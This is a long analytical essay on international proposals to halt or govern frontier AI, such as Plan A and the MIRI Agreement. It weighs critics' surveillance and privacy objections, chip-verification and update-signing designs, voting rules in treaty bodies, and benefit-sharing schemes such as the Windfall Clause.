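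The critic added that open-weight models protect even people who never use them. If enough people use private AI, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they come under threat. Supporters of strong encryption make the same argument. The critic said competitive open models had a low chance of surviving in any case, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them.

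One participant argued that any plan to spread power could, with a small change, keep its controls but give the power to whoever runs them. Dropping data deletion would change Plan A in this way. The American and Chinese governments would negotiate the terms, and it's unclear why either would insist on protecting the other's citizens, or its own. A member of the project replied that power shared among several governments, some of them democracies, is much better than power held by one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the two governments would keep the promise to delete data when they negotiate.

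### Krier on the power of the state

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A focuses on the wrong concentration of power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes his criticism. Krier argues that states have enabled the worst horrors of the past more often than companies have. Network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training computing would give governments tools for repression. The plan's verification would detect a country that broke the agreement, but it would do little to stop a government from abusing the system. He might accept such powers if they came with real checks on the state, but he found the plan's appendix on the subject unpersuasive.

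The project answers that governments already hold this power. They can see what happens in data centres if they want to, and an American president can use the Defense Production Act to direct a company or use export controls to block its models. On this view, the taps would take power away from Washington, because the public and foreign governments would learn what only the American government can learn now.

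The transparency argument is stronger for research than for private conversations. Publishing a company's training code lets outsiders notice a dangerous or dishonest project. Nobody proposes to publish users' conversations, so transparency would not protect users in the same way. A commenter also objected that a government that seizes control of a company today faces political backlash and may lose in court. A treaty that granted this power in advance would reduce the backlash.

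In the same discussion, a project member conceded that Plan A would increase government involvement in AI, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects the result to be bad. The member added that the plan relies on markets where possible, for example by letting companies trade permits. The project had accused Krier of seriously misrepresenting it, but several commenters thought that some of the errors it alleged were disagreements.

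### The repurposing argument

Most of these objections depend on a prediction of repurposing. The argument has three premises:

1. A verification system must be updatable.
2. States control the updates, or the companies that make them.
3. States have widened such powers before.

The conclusion is that a system for checking a halt will in time become a system for watching people.

The premise about updates is hard to dispute, because limits on training have to fall as algorithms improve and operators have to repair security flaws. Many designs can also take on new tasks without new equipment. Cankaya calls the combination of taps and sealed rooms a "versatile platform". Switching from checking which model runs to checking how people use it would require only new software in the sealed room. Although nobody can reprogram a passive glass splitter, someone can replace the device that reads its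 signal.

States would also control most of these systems. American and Chinese representatives would lead the MIRI Agreement's council, and the companies that hold the signing keys for the main commercial chips are subject to American law. But domestic institutions might restrain a government. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the United States as if its president could command the laboratories. Congress controls spending, courts hear constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman presents these as obstacles to a deal, but they would also give Americans ways to resist its misuse. He adds that AI could concentrate power further in China's party-state, where citizens have few comparable protections.

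American surveillance law offers clear examples of the third premise. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In *government ai is coming for your data*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, describes how the government has abused a loophole that lets it search this material for Americans' messages. In 2015 Congress prohibited the bulk collection of domestic data under the same act, and agencies have since got around the prohibition by buying data from commercial brokers. Arms inspection offers another example. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

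Alexander's counterexamples are eggs, milk and medicines, which governments have inspected for decades without turning the inspectors into secret police. The difference may be what the inspectors collect. Surveillance powers tend to grow when officials hold information about people that other officials want. Police would have little use for a register of chips in warehouses and even less for a collection of hashes, but they would find an archive of everyone's conversations with AI extremely useful. The repurposing argument is therefore much stronger against systems that keep readable text than against those that count chips or measure electricity.

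Commenters made related points in June 2026, when a researcher proposed monitoring AI with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of chips. One compared the idea to supposedly privacy-preserving systems for keeping children off the internet. The commenter argued that people who sincerely want to protect privacy propose these systems, and then agencies that want to spy on everyone take them over. The private and intrusive versions differ little technically, so building the private one makes the intrusive one easier to introduce.

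Another commenter distrusted the hardware because companies have for decades used protected chips to enforce copy protection on music and films and to control which programs people can run on their own devices. Attestation serves this purpose well because it lets a company remotely refuse to deal with a machine whose owner has changed the software. The commenter thought nothing good could come from a technology that makes a computer obey someone other than its owner.

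A more sympathetic commenter answered that these chips can also protect users. People already tell AI services intimate things, and using an attested service that cannot read their messages is safer than trusting a company's promise. But the commenter also wished that a central authority had long controlled which software all servers run, because AI safety rules would then be easy to add. The commenter's examples of what such an authority might do included fighting child exploitation and preventing criticism of the government.

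### Safeguards and their cost in flexibility

Designers have proposed several ways to make repurposing harder. Open designs let outsiders look for hidden functions in the chips and their software, so a government could not secretly add a feature that copies users' messages. But openness doesn't prevent a government from adding such a feature in public. Requiring every party to examine each update first would also delay it, which is a serious drawback when attackers are already exploiting the flaw the update fixes.

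A second safeguard is to require signatures from several key-holders before a chip accepts an update. More signatures make abuse less likely but also make it easier for one party to block a repair. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 30% chance of approving an abusive update and a 90% chance of promptly approving an urgent repair. If they decide independently, the results are as follows:

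| Signatures required | Chance that an abusive update passes | Chance that an urgent repair passes promptly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

These probabilities are invented, and governments don't decide independently. If all five always voted together, an abusive update would have a 30% chance of passing no matter how many signatures the chip required. The safeguard therefore depends on choosing key-holders with different interests. Giving keys to courts, privacy regulators or civil-society groups would protect citizens better than giving them only to rival governments, but the American and Chinese governments would then have to share control of their own security with outsiders.

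Manufacturers could also fix the rules permanently in the hardware, so that a chip built only to count its own operations could not later be changed to read messages. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after five years produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. If it fell tenfold each year, the same run would match one of 10^29 FLOP today. A compromise would be to fix the kind of rule in hardware and let the key-holders change only the numerical limit. The chip still couldn't be switched from counting to reading, but the rule also couldn't be replaced if counting operations stopped working for a new form of AI.

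In comments that *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, praises the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a few powers could each shut down computing worldwide. Such a shutdown would harm the power that ordered it as much as everyone else, which makes it a poor tool for persecuting dissidents. Buterin finds it less dangerous than a switch that lets governments cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

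The same property makes the switch a crude way to enforce a treaty. A government that found one illegal training run could not use it without wrecking its own economy along with its rival's. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country less dependent on AI chips might trigger the shutdown for economic advantage. Evidence of dangerous AI would also be less clear than a radar image of approaching missiles, so the other side could not be sure why its rival had acted.

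### MIRI's reply to the charge of authoritarianism

MIRI faced this charge before it published its draft treaty. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) describes an earlier MIRI paper on the technical requirements for a halt as an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objects to chip tracking, centralised data centres, and surveillance and kill switches built into hardware, and warns that corrupt officials could abuse such a system.

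Scher and colleagues consider this danger smaller than the danger from continued development, which would give governments better tools for surveillance and repression. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends strict monitoring by citing treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedent. That precedent is uneven because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body.

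MIRI's comparison is reasonable within its limits, but the treaty would leave today's AI in use, and that AI is already good enough for a great deal of surveillance. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, treat AI mass surveillance as a danger that governments can act against now. They recommend bans on facial recognition, limits on how long organisations keep data, and the break-up of alliances between states and technology companies. None of these measures requires a halt, so governments have options besides MIRI's treaty and the present course.

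A government could adopt both a halt and strong privacy laws, but limits on data retention would conflict with checks that rerun old requests. MIRI could reduce this conflict by preferring checks that don't require storing requests, such as limits on the connections between chips. The treaty's research ban would still involve interviews and informants.

### Chipmakers and digital-rights groups

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, opposes mandatory controls inside them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers and hostile states, because nobody can guarantee that only the right people will use it. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the American government decrypt communications. Researchers found serious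 flaws in it.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to say this. Members of Congress had proposed location checks for exported chips, and a few days before the post, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain supposed backdoors in its H20 chip. Foreign customers have good reason to avoid a product that the US government can switch off. Nvidia is less hostile to tools that its customers control. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

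Reber's security argument deserves weight whatever the motive, because researchers have often broken the protected areas of commercial chips. It applies most directly to Plan A's shutdown software and to guard processors that can disable a chip. A treaty could avoid much of Nvidia's objection by relying on network taps and recomputation, which need no switch inside the chip.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, examined attestation long before anyone proposed it for AI treaties. In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), Seth Schoen welcomed features such as protected memory but warned that attestation would let companies punish people for changing the software on their own computers. He proposed an "owner override", which would let owners make their machines report different software from what was running. This would defeat copy protection, but it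 would also defeat treaty verification, because the owner of the data centre is the person the inspector suspects. Encrypting users' data does not settle the dispute over who should control the report, which is more than twenty years old.

Doubts about whether the technology is ready also predate Plan A. In the discussion under *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, a critic objected that advocates were citing a proposal for private chip monitoring as a working method when it was closer to a research project. Parts of the technology have since entered commercial use, but nobody has built a complete system for a treaty.

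### Where the named critics stand

None of the critics in these exchanges has accepted the privacy argument outright, but two would accept some controls under certain conditions. Buterin is unsure whether superintelligence is near and suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay in Brian Chau's newsletter, considers hardware limits the most feasible way to restrict AI without overriding individual rights, and says a FLOP limit applies equally to large and small companies, whereas licensing tends to favour established ones. But the essay strongly opposes monitoring engineers and researchers, which the MIRI Agreement requires.

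*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who rejects the plan. He grants that its designers mean to prevent authoritarianism, but says its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok opposes making large sacrifices of property rights or giving new institutions much power while the risks and solutions remain unclear.

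| Critic | Response | Main objection | What might change the critic's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | Conditional | Superintelligence may not be near | Agreed warning signs coming true |
| *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* | Conditional | Monitoring of researchers | Limiting the controls to hardware |
| *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* | Rejects Plan A as written | Nothing enforces the promise to delete conversations | Perhaps enforceable privacy and open-weight models |
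| Séb Krier | Rejects | New tools for state repression | Real checks on state power |
| Ramez Naam | Rejects | Threat to free speech and privacy | Evidence of rapid AI progress, loss of control and hostile AI |
| Maxwell Tabarrok | Rejects | Loss of property rights and too much power for new institutions | A very clear account of the risks and solutions |

Better verification technology would help most with the complaint about deleted conversations. It would do little to answer Naam or Tabarrok, who mainly doubt that the danger justifies the powers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected their remarks, replies that Naam compares Plan A with a world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes wrong. Mowshowitz also argues that free countries already tolerate worse intrusions for weaker reasons, as they did during the Covid pandemic, though he doesn't endorse all of Plan A's restrictions.

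Mowshowitz thinks people divide mainly over whether they expect superintelligence soon. Krier disagrees and says their reactions depend on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments. At least one participant in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* fits Krier's account better, because they firmly expect superintelligence and give that as one reason for their scepticism about Plan A's proposals.

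## International agencies: who decides and who gets access

Advocates of a halt answer the exclusion objection partly by proposing international agencies. A country that gave up developing advanced AI would get a vote on how others develop it, access to the resulting systems, or both. With only a vote, it could help set the limits but still fall behind economically. If it had only access, it could lose that whenever the voting countries changed the rules. The proposals therefore differ in who votes, who inspects and who may use the AI.

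### One laboratory for the world

The most centralised proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give a single laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium would use it to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work. Everyone else would have to stop at 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling MIRI also chose two years later. The laboratory would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if it failed, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

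National governments would do most of the inspecting. They would order cloud companies to block large training runs, and member states would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already record the size of their customers' jobs. But those records would not cover a run in a government's own data centre. The proposal also includes controls on the supply of chips.

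MAGIC is meant to give meaningful influence over AI to states that would otherwise be bystanders, but the proposal contains no voting rule. It is more specific about benefits. The first would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which the laboratory could share with every member at almost no extra cost. Later, general-purpose systems might earn large profits. Members would have to agree on how to divide them, which would be harder because a larger share for one country means a smaller share for another.

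Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the moratorium but would limit participation in the most advanced research, so few members would see inside the laboratory. Its computers would have no internet connection, its scientists would work in separate groups, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Staff would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. A member with no scientists inside would have to trust the laboratory's account of what it had discovered and why it was withholding some of it. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would give more countries a site but make secrets harder to protect.

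Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which divides these powers among several institutions. Member states would set and enforce limits through an international commission, a tribunal would settle disputes, and a joint laboratory called GUARD would do the advanced research. The separate tribunal matters to small countries because the commission would not judge their challenges to its own decisions. GUARD raises the same question of access as MAGIC. One reader of the plan suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, to raise money. That might win over the industry, but poor countries would get only the access they could pay for.

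### The Executive Council and its technical body

The MIRI Agreement would create an Executive Council to govern the treaty, but no joint laboratory. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and MIRI says they might be its only ones. The two countries would have to agree on policy, the budget and the choice of a Director-General to run the technical body. Each could also veto that body's decisions.

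The council could admit other states that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, home of ASML, fits this description much better than Nigeria does. The council could also invite selected countries to join a debate and read sensitive information, but without a vote. Other members could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, so a country could be bound by terms it had never accepted. The council's members would pay the regular budget, which spares poorer countries the cost but leaves them no contribution to withhold in protest.

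Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. It would then have a member's obligations without the formal rights.

Under the agreement, a government could use a model it had not trained only with the owner's permission. The technical body could test newly trained models, but it might give members only a summary of the results. The Director-General could release details if doing so might reduce the chance of human extinction. Secrecy is useful because detailed results could reveal which training methods work best. But the technical body shares what it receives with the American and Chinese governments, so the secrecy would mainly affect everyone else.

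### A medical model under the MIRI rules

Suppose the health ministry of Colombia, a middle-income country, wants to train a new model on chest scans and patient notes. The run would take 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which monitoring begins and a tenth of the ceiling. 100 H100s running at 40% of capacity would finish it in about 29 days. The chips would cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices.

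Colombia would first have to join the treaty, because non-members could not own a cluster of this size. The project would then need several approvals:

| Stage | Who decides | What could stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | Technical body | It must approve the transfer, though it normally would between members |
| Submitting the code, data and FLOP estimate | Technical body | It can refuse if it gets too little access to the data |
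| Starting the run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either can refuse or demand changes, and every method must be on an approved list |
| Continuing the run | Technical body | It can ask for copies of the model and order a pause |

The second stage weakens the privacy argument. With network taps and hashes, inspectors would not need to read anyone's records, but at this stage the technical body's staff could examine all the training data, including the patient notes. Scher and colleagues would have Colombia supervise and log this access and would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices away, but foreign officials could still read the records.

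Colombia might save money by adapting an existing model. But the treaty bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and this project would use exactly that much. In an emergency, the Director-General could also lower the limits for 30 days, about as long as the whole training run, without asking the council.

The draft allows for projects like this one by listing medical technology among the activities that the technical body may exempt, by presuming approval or by allowing a run above the ceiling. But either the United States or China could veto the exemption, and the draft does not specify whether an exempt project would still need both inspectors' signatures.

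Suppose the Chinese inspector refuses to sign. The training rules set no deadline for a decision and provide no appeal, so Colombia would have to use the treaty's general dispute procedure. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Colombia was still dissatisfied, it could ask the Executive Council to adjudicate. China and the United States both sit on that council, which acts only by consensus, so either could block a ruling against its own inspector.

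States cannot appeal the council's decisions to a court. Scher and colleagues based their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their draft omits that step. Colombia could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would then have to surrender or disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

An earlier draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would treat Colombia better. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, that would count as approval. The agency could extend the deadline, but Colombia could appeal against excessive delay. The agency would keep information about the run confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would inform every member.

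### Why MIRI wants few decision-makers

That earlier draft gives each country one vote in an annual conference. The conference would elect ten of the fifteen members of an executive council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the elected members could outvote the United States and China even if those two voted together.

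Scher and colleagues replaced this council with a smaller one because an agreement adapts fastest when few parties have to approve a change. Suppose each council member has a 90% chance of accepting an urgent change and decides independently. Two members with vetoes would pass the change 81% of the time, and fifteen members with vetoes only 21%. But fifteen members voting by majority would pass it more than 99.9% of the time. The need for speed is therefore a reason to limit vetoes, but it doesn't explain why other countries should have no vote.

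The political explanation is more convincing. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty serves their national interests. Neither the United States nor China would readily let a group of smaller countries decide what happens in its data centres.

Consensus also has a drawback for safety. Scher and colleagues value it because neither power could relax the rules alone. But a fixed ceiling becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the council would have to keep lowering it by consensus. If the Director-General lowered the ceiling in an emergency, either power could restore the old one after 30 days by withholding its approval.

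### Voting in existing agencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for chemical ones. Both give smaller states more power than MIRI would:

| Body | Members with a vote | Rule for most important decisions | Can one state block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | Majority; two-thirds for the budget | No |
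| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Two-thirds | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, any of the five permanent members |
| MIRI's earlier draft | 15 | Majority | No |
| MIRI Agreement | 2 at first | Consensus | Yes, either member |

Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the IAEA's board, but the two have very different voting rules. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding. Under the council's rules, China alone could have blocked such a finding.

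The IAEA cannot impose serious penalties, however. It reports violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty. Smaller states help decide whether a state broke the rules, while the great powers decide on the punishment. An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way, with a broad council judging disputes like Colombia's and a small one handling emergencies and the use of force.

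The OPCW's rules also make it harder to stop an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues model their short-notice inspections on these but require American and Chinese approval, so either country could prevent one on its own territory. No state requested a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, however, so making inspections hard to block does not guarantee that states will request them.

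Disagreement over a veto also helped defeat the first plan for international control of nuclear technology. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. States that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

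The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also opposed intrusive inspections and refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the Americans could usually win a majority. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

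Like Baruch's authority, MAGIC would place all the dangerous work under one international body, and it would have to resolve the same dispute over control. The MIRI Agreement avoids that dispute between the two strongest powers by giving each of them a veto. It is still open to the Soviet complaint about timing, because today's leading countries would keep their strongest models. Few of the excluded countries could respond as the Soviet Union did, so the arrangement would be easier to enforce, though no fairer.

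### Plan A's terms for other countries

Plan A would cover the whole world, although its story is mostly about the United States and China. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, every country would declare its computing hardware and training would stop everywhere. After long negotiations, training would resume under the plan's rules on research transparency.

Scientists in any country could then study the published algorithms, but they would still need chips to build their own systems. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would tell manufacturers to supply only licensed customers and would audit the factories together. The post describes the other countries that make these chips as "client states kept on very short leashes".

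80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles of the plan, one of which is to let companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities. This would spread power more widely than a race between two countries. But with leading companies in only three to six countries, most of the world would remain customers. The Consortium, the group of governments behind the deal, would also ensure that publicly released AI was bad at AI research, which would make it harder for customers to use it to catch up.

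Some countries would host data centres for the rival powers. In the story, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips before losing them. The threat of such losses discourages both powers from leaving the deal. Canada and Mongolia would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy, but the data centres on their soil would be the first targets in a crisis.

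The Consortium would ban a training practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally exist to limit this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to allow outcomes that differ from what the balance of power alone would produce. The paper also doubts that either the United States or China would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

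A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The member argued that public research and the threat of mutual losses would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. This arrangement may reduce the danger from AI, but it offers little to small countries, which have little bargaining power. Even the United States and China might not agree on access. Friedman argues that the concessions that would attract China, published algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject.

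The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who votes | Who inspects | Who may use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states, by an unspecified rule | National governments, which also check one another | Members share discoveries and later profits; few see the research |
| *A Narrow Path* | Member states, through a commission | The commission and national regulators | Depends on what GUARD releases |
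| MIRI's earlier draft | All members, and a council of 15 | An international agency | Owners of permitted models and their customers |
| MIRI Agreement | The United States and China at first | Both powers and the technical body | Owners of permitted models and their customers |
| Plan A | Governments, according to bargaining power | American and Chinese auditors; the public can check research | A few countries build frontier AI; others buy access and read the algorithms |

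None of these designs clearly gives an ordinary member both control and access. MIRI's earlier draft offers the most control, while MAGIC and Plan A offer more access. The value of access without a vote depends on whether someone can take it away. Nobody could take back a medicine's formula once MAGIC had given it to a country, or an algorithm once it had been published under Plan A. But a country that only rents a model from a foreign data centre can lose access suddenly, so it has much more reason to insist on a vote.

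### Who judges the evidence

Inspections help only if officials act on what they find. One critic of Plan A points out that the plan's own account of how it might fail has the monitoring mostly working and people explaining away the results. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee. Officials underestimate a system's risks because they want their own project to succeed, or a leader decides it is time to race ahead and dares the world to object. Better monitoring tools would not correct any of these mistakes.

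Plan A's defenders can reply that it relies on incentives, so it doesn't need wise officials. Even a reckless leader has a reason to keep the deal if the country would lose its data centres by breaking it. Incentives work best against deliberate cheating and much less well against an official who sincerely believes that a dangerous system is safe, because that official sees no violation to punish. Public research is a better safeguard against this kind of mistake because outside scientists could point it out, though they could not force the official to correct it.

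The MIRI Agreement relies instead on rivalry between the American and Chinese agencies, which would assess the evidence separately, so an excuse that satisfied one government might not satisfy the other. Decisions would require consensus, which favours caution before a training run because a single refusal is enough to stop it. But consensus would also be needed to act on a suspected violation. If American intelligence found signs of a secret Chinese project, China could veto both the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty.

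The United States could then act without the council. Scher and colleagues would let any member take "protective actions" on credible evidence. These would start with measures such as sanctions and could extend, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding that it had misread the evidence. Colombia would have the same right to act, but it would have no veto and, in practice, could not stop a great power.

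## Funds and access in exchange for restraint, and the nuclear precedent

Under the MIRI Agreement, a country like Colombia would have no vote and could lose a dispute to either great power. Advocates can still try to make membership worthwhile through benefit-sharing.

### Resources, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides possible offers into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

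The resources are computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. Sharing them offers the most independence, because local developers could build systems for their own languages, crops and diseases. It is also expensive, and each resource depends on the others. A data centre is of little use without engineers, who often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. These resources could also help someone build a dangerous system.

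A country that is given access to AI models doesn't have to pay to develop its own. Governments could subsidise that access, as donors already subsidise vaccines for poorer countries, or companies could charge less where incomes are lower. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling fast, so cost may become a smaller obstacle than infrastructure. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023.

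Money is the most flexible offer because a government that needs clinics more than AI can spend it on clinics. But giving it away could be hard for company directors, who have duties to shareholders, and for politicians, who answer to voters. Donors would also have to choose between paying foreign governments, some of them corrupt, and paying citizens directly, which those governments might resent.

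A halt would change what each offer is worth:

| What is shared | Gain for the recipient | Main risk | Under the MIRI Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Local systems and less dependence | Misuse, or a recipient that keeps the chips and breaks the deal | Larger clusters stay in monitored sites, and sharing some training methods becomes illegal |
| Access | Immediate use without development costs | The provider can cut it off | Existing models stay available, but much stronger ones don't arrive |
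| Money | Freedom to spend it on anything | Donors stop paying | Legal, but the expected AI profits may never appear |

Dennis and colleagues see a drawback in moving chips and engineers away from the leading developers, because it could slow progress at the frontier, but a supporter of a halt would not count that as a loss. They also warn that sharing technology can speed up a race by bringing a lagging country close enough to compete. A verified halt would reduce this danger while it lasted, but a country that had received chips and training would be better placed to race if the halt collapsed.

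### Chips for Peace and the problem of taking things back

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines benefit-sharing with safety rules. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI within their borders, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting them. Each commitment supports the others. The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, while export controls on chips and cloud computing keep outsiders from getting the technology without following the rules. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

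The plan would regulate frontier AI rather than halt it, so members would share in a growing industry. Countries could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead the design of these offers, partly because earlier programmes disappointed poorer countries and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

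*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar exchange, the Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Here, too, access to chips is a main reason to join.

A more recent proposal from Oxford, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), includes restraint in its definition of benefit-sharing. Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient countries would need to have in place first. On this view, limits on dangerous AI are a condition of sharing the rest fairly, rather than a concession poor countries make to rich ones.

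The designers of all these schemes have to decide whether the donor can take the benefit back. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep its chips and model weights. Donors can prevent this by renting out access they control. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on how the United States might trade benefits for agreements, lists further ways to keep control, such as offering models one to three generations old, monitoring their use or slowing them down. But each of these measures protects the donor by making the recipient more dependent. Dennis and colleagues fear that a powerful state could later threaten to withdraw access unless the recipient changed unrelated policies.

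The same blog post distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, whereas power-sharing shifts it, for example by giving another state control rights over the most advanced models. The post argues that benefits alone may not persuade a country to give up something important, such as its own advanced AI programme. Benefits might be enough for a small country with no such programme, but France or India would probably want a share of control as well.

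### The Windfall Clause, worked through for one firm

The best-known plan for sharing money is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share rises in bands, like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything more. A longer report from the Future of Humanity Institute counts profits before income tax.

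In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Band, as a share of world output | Profits in the band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

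The company gives away just under 10% of its profits and keeps more than $4.5 trillion. That donation would be more than twice what all wealthy donor countries gave in development aid in 2024.

The proposal relies on companies signing while such profits are still unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of reaching this level and discount future payments at 10% a year. They put the expected cost at about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting an annual payment that starts in 2060 gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a leading technology company. They also point out that, unlike most tax revenue, the money could cross borders.

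A company may regret the promise once the profits seem likely. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, because investors wanted a more conventional company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use accounting tricks or refuse to pay, and that the contract alone probably could not prevent this.

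### Who pays if the frontier closes

The Windfall Clause assumes that someone will build AI powerful enough to transform the economy, which a halt is meant to prevent. At today's world output of about $115 trillion, the same rates would exempt the first $115 billion of a company's annual profits. Very few companies earn $150 billion a year, and one that does would owe 1% of the remaining $35 billion, or $350 million. A company would have to earn more than $1.1 trillion a year to owe $10 billion.

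Profits might still grow under a halt. Businesses have not yet found every use for today's models, and developers would save the billions they now spend on training new ones. But no company could pull far ahead of its rivals with a better model, so competition would probably lower prices. Lower prices would help users everywhere, including in poor countries, but would leave less profit for a fund. Raising the money would be easier under Plan A, which expects the economy to keep growing fast during the slowdown.

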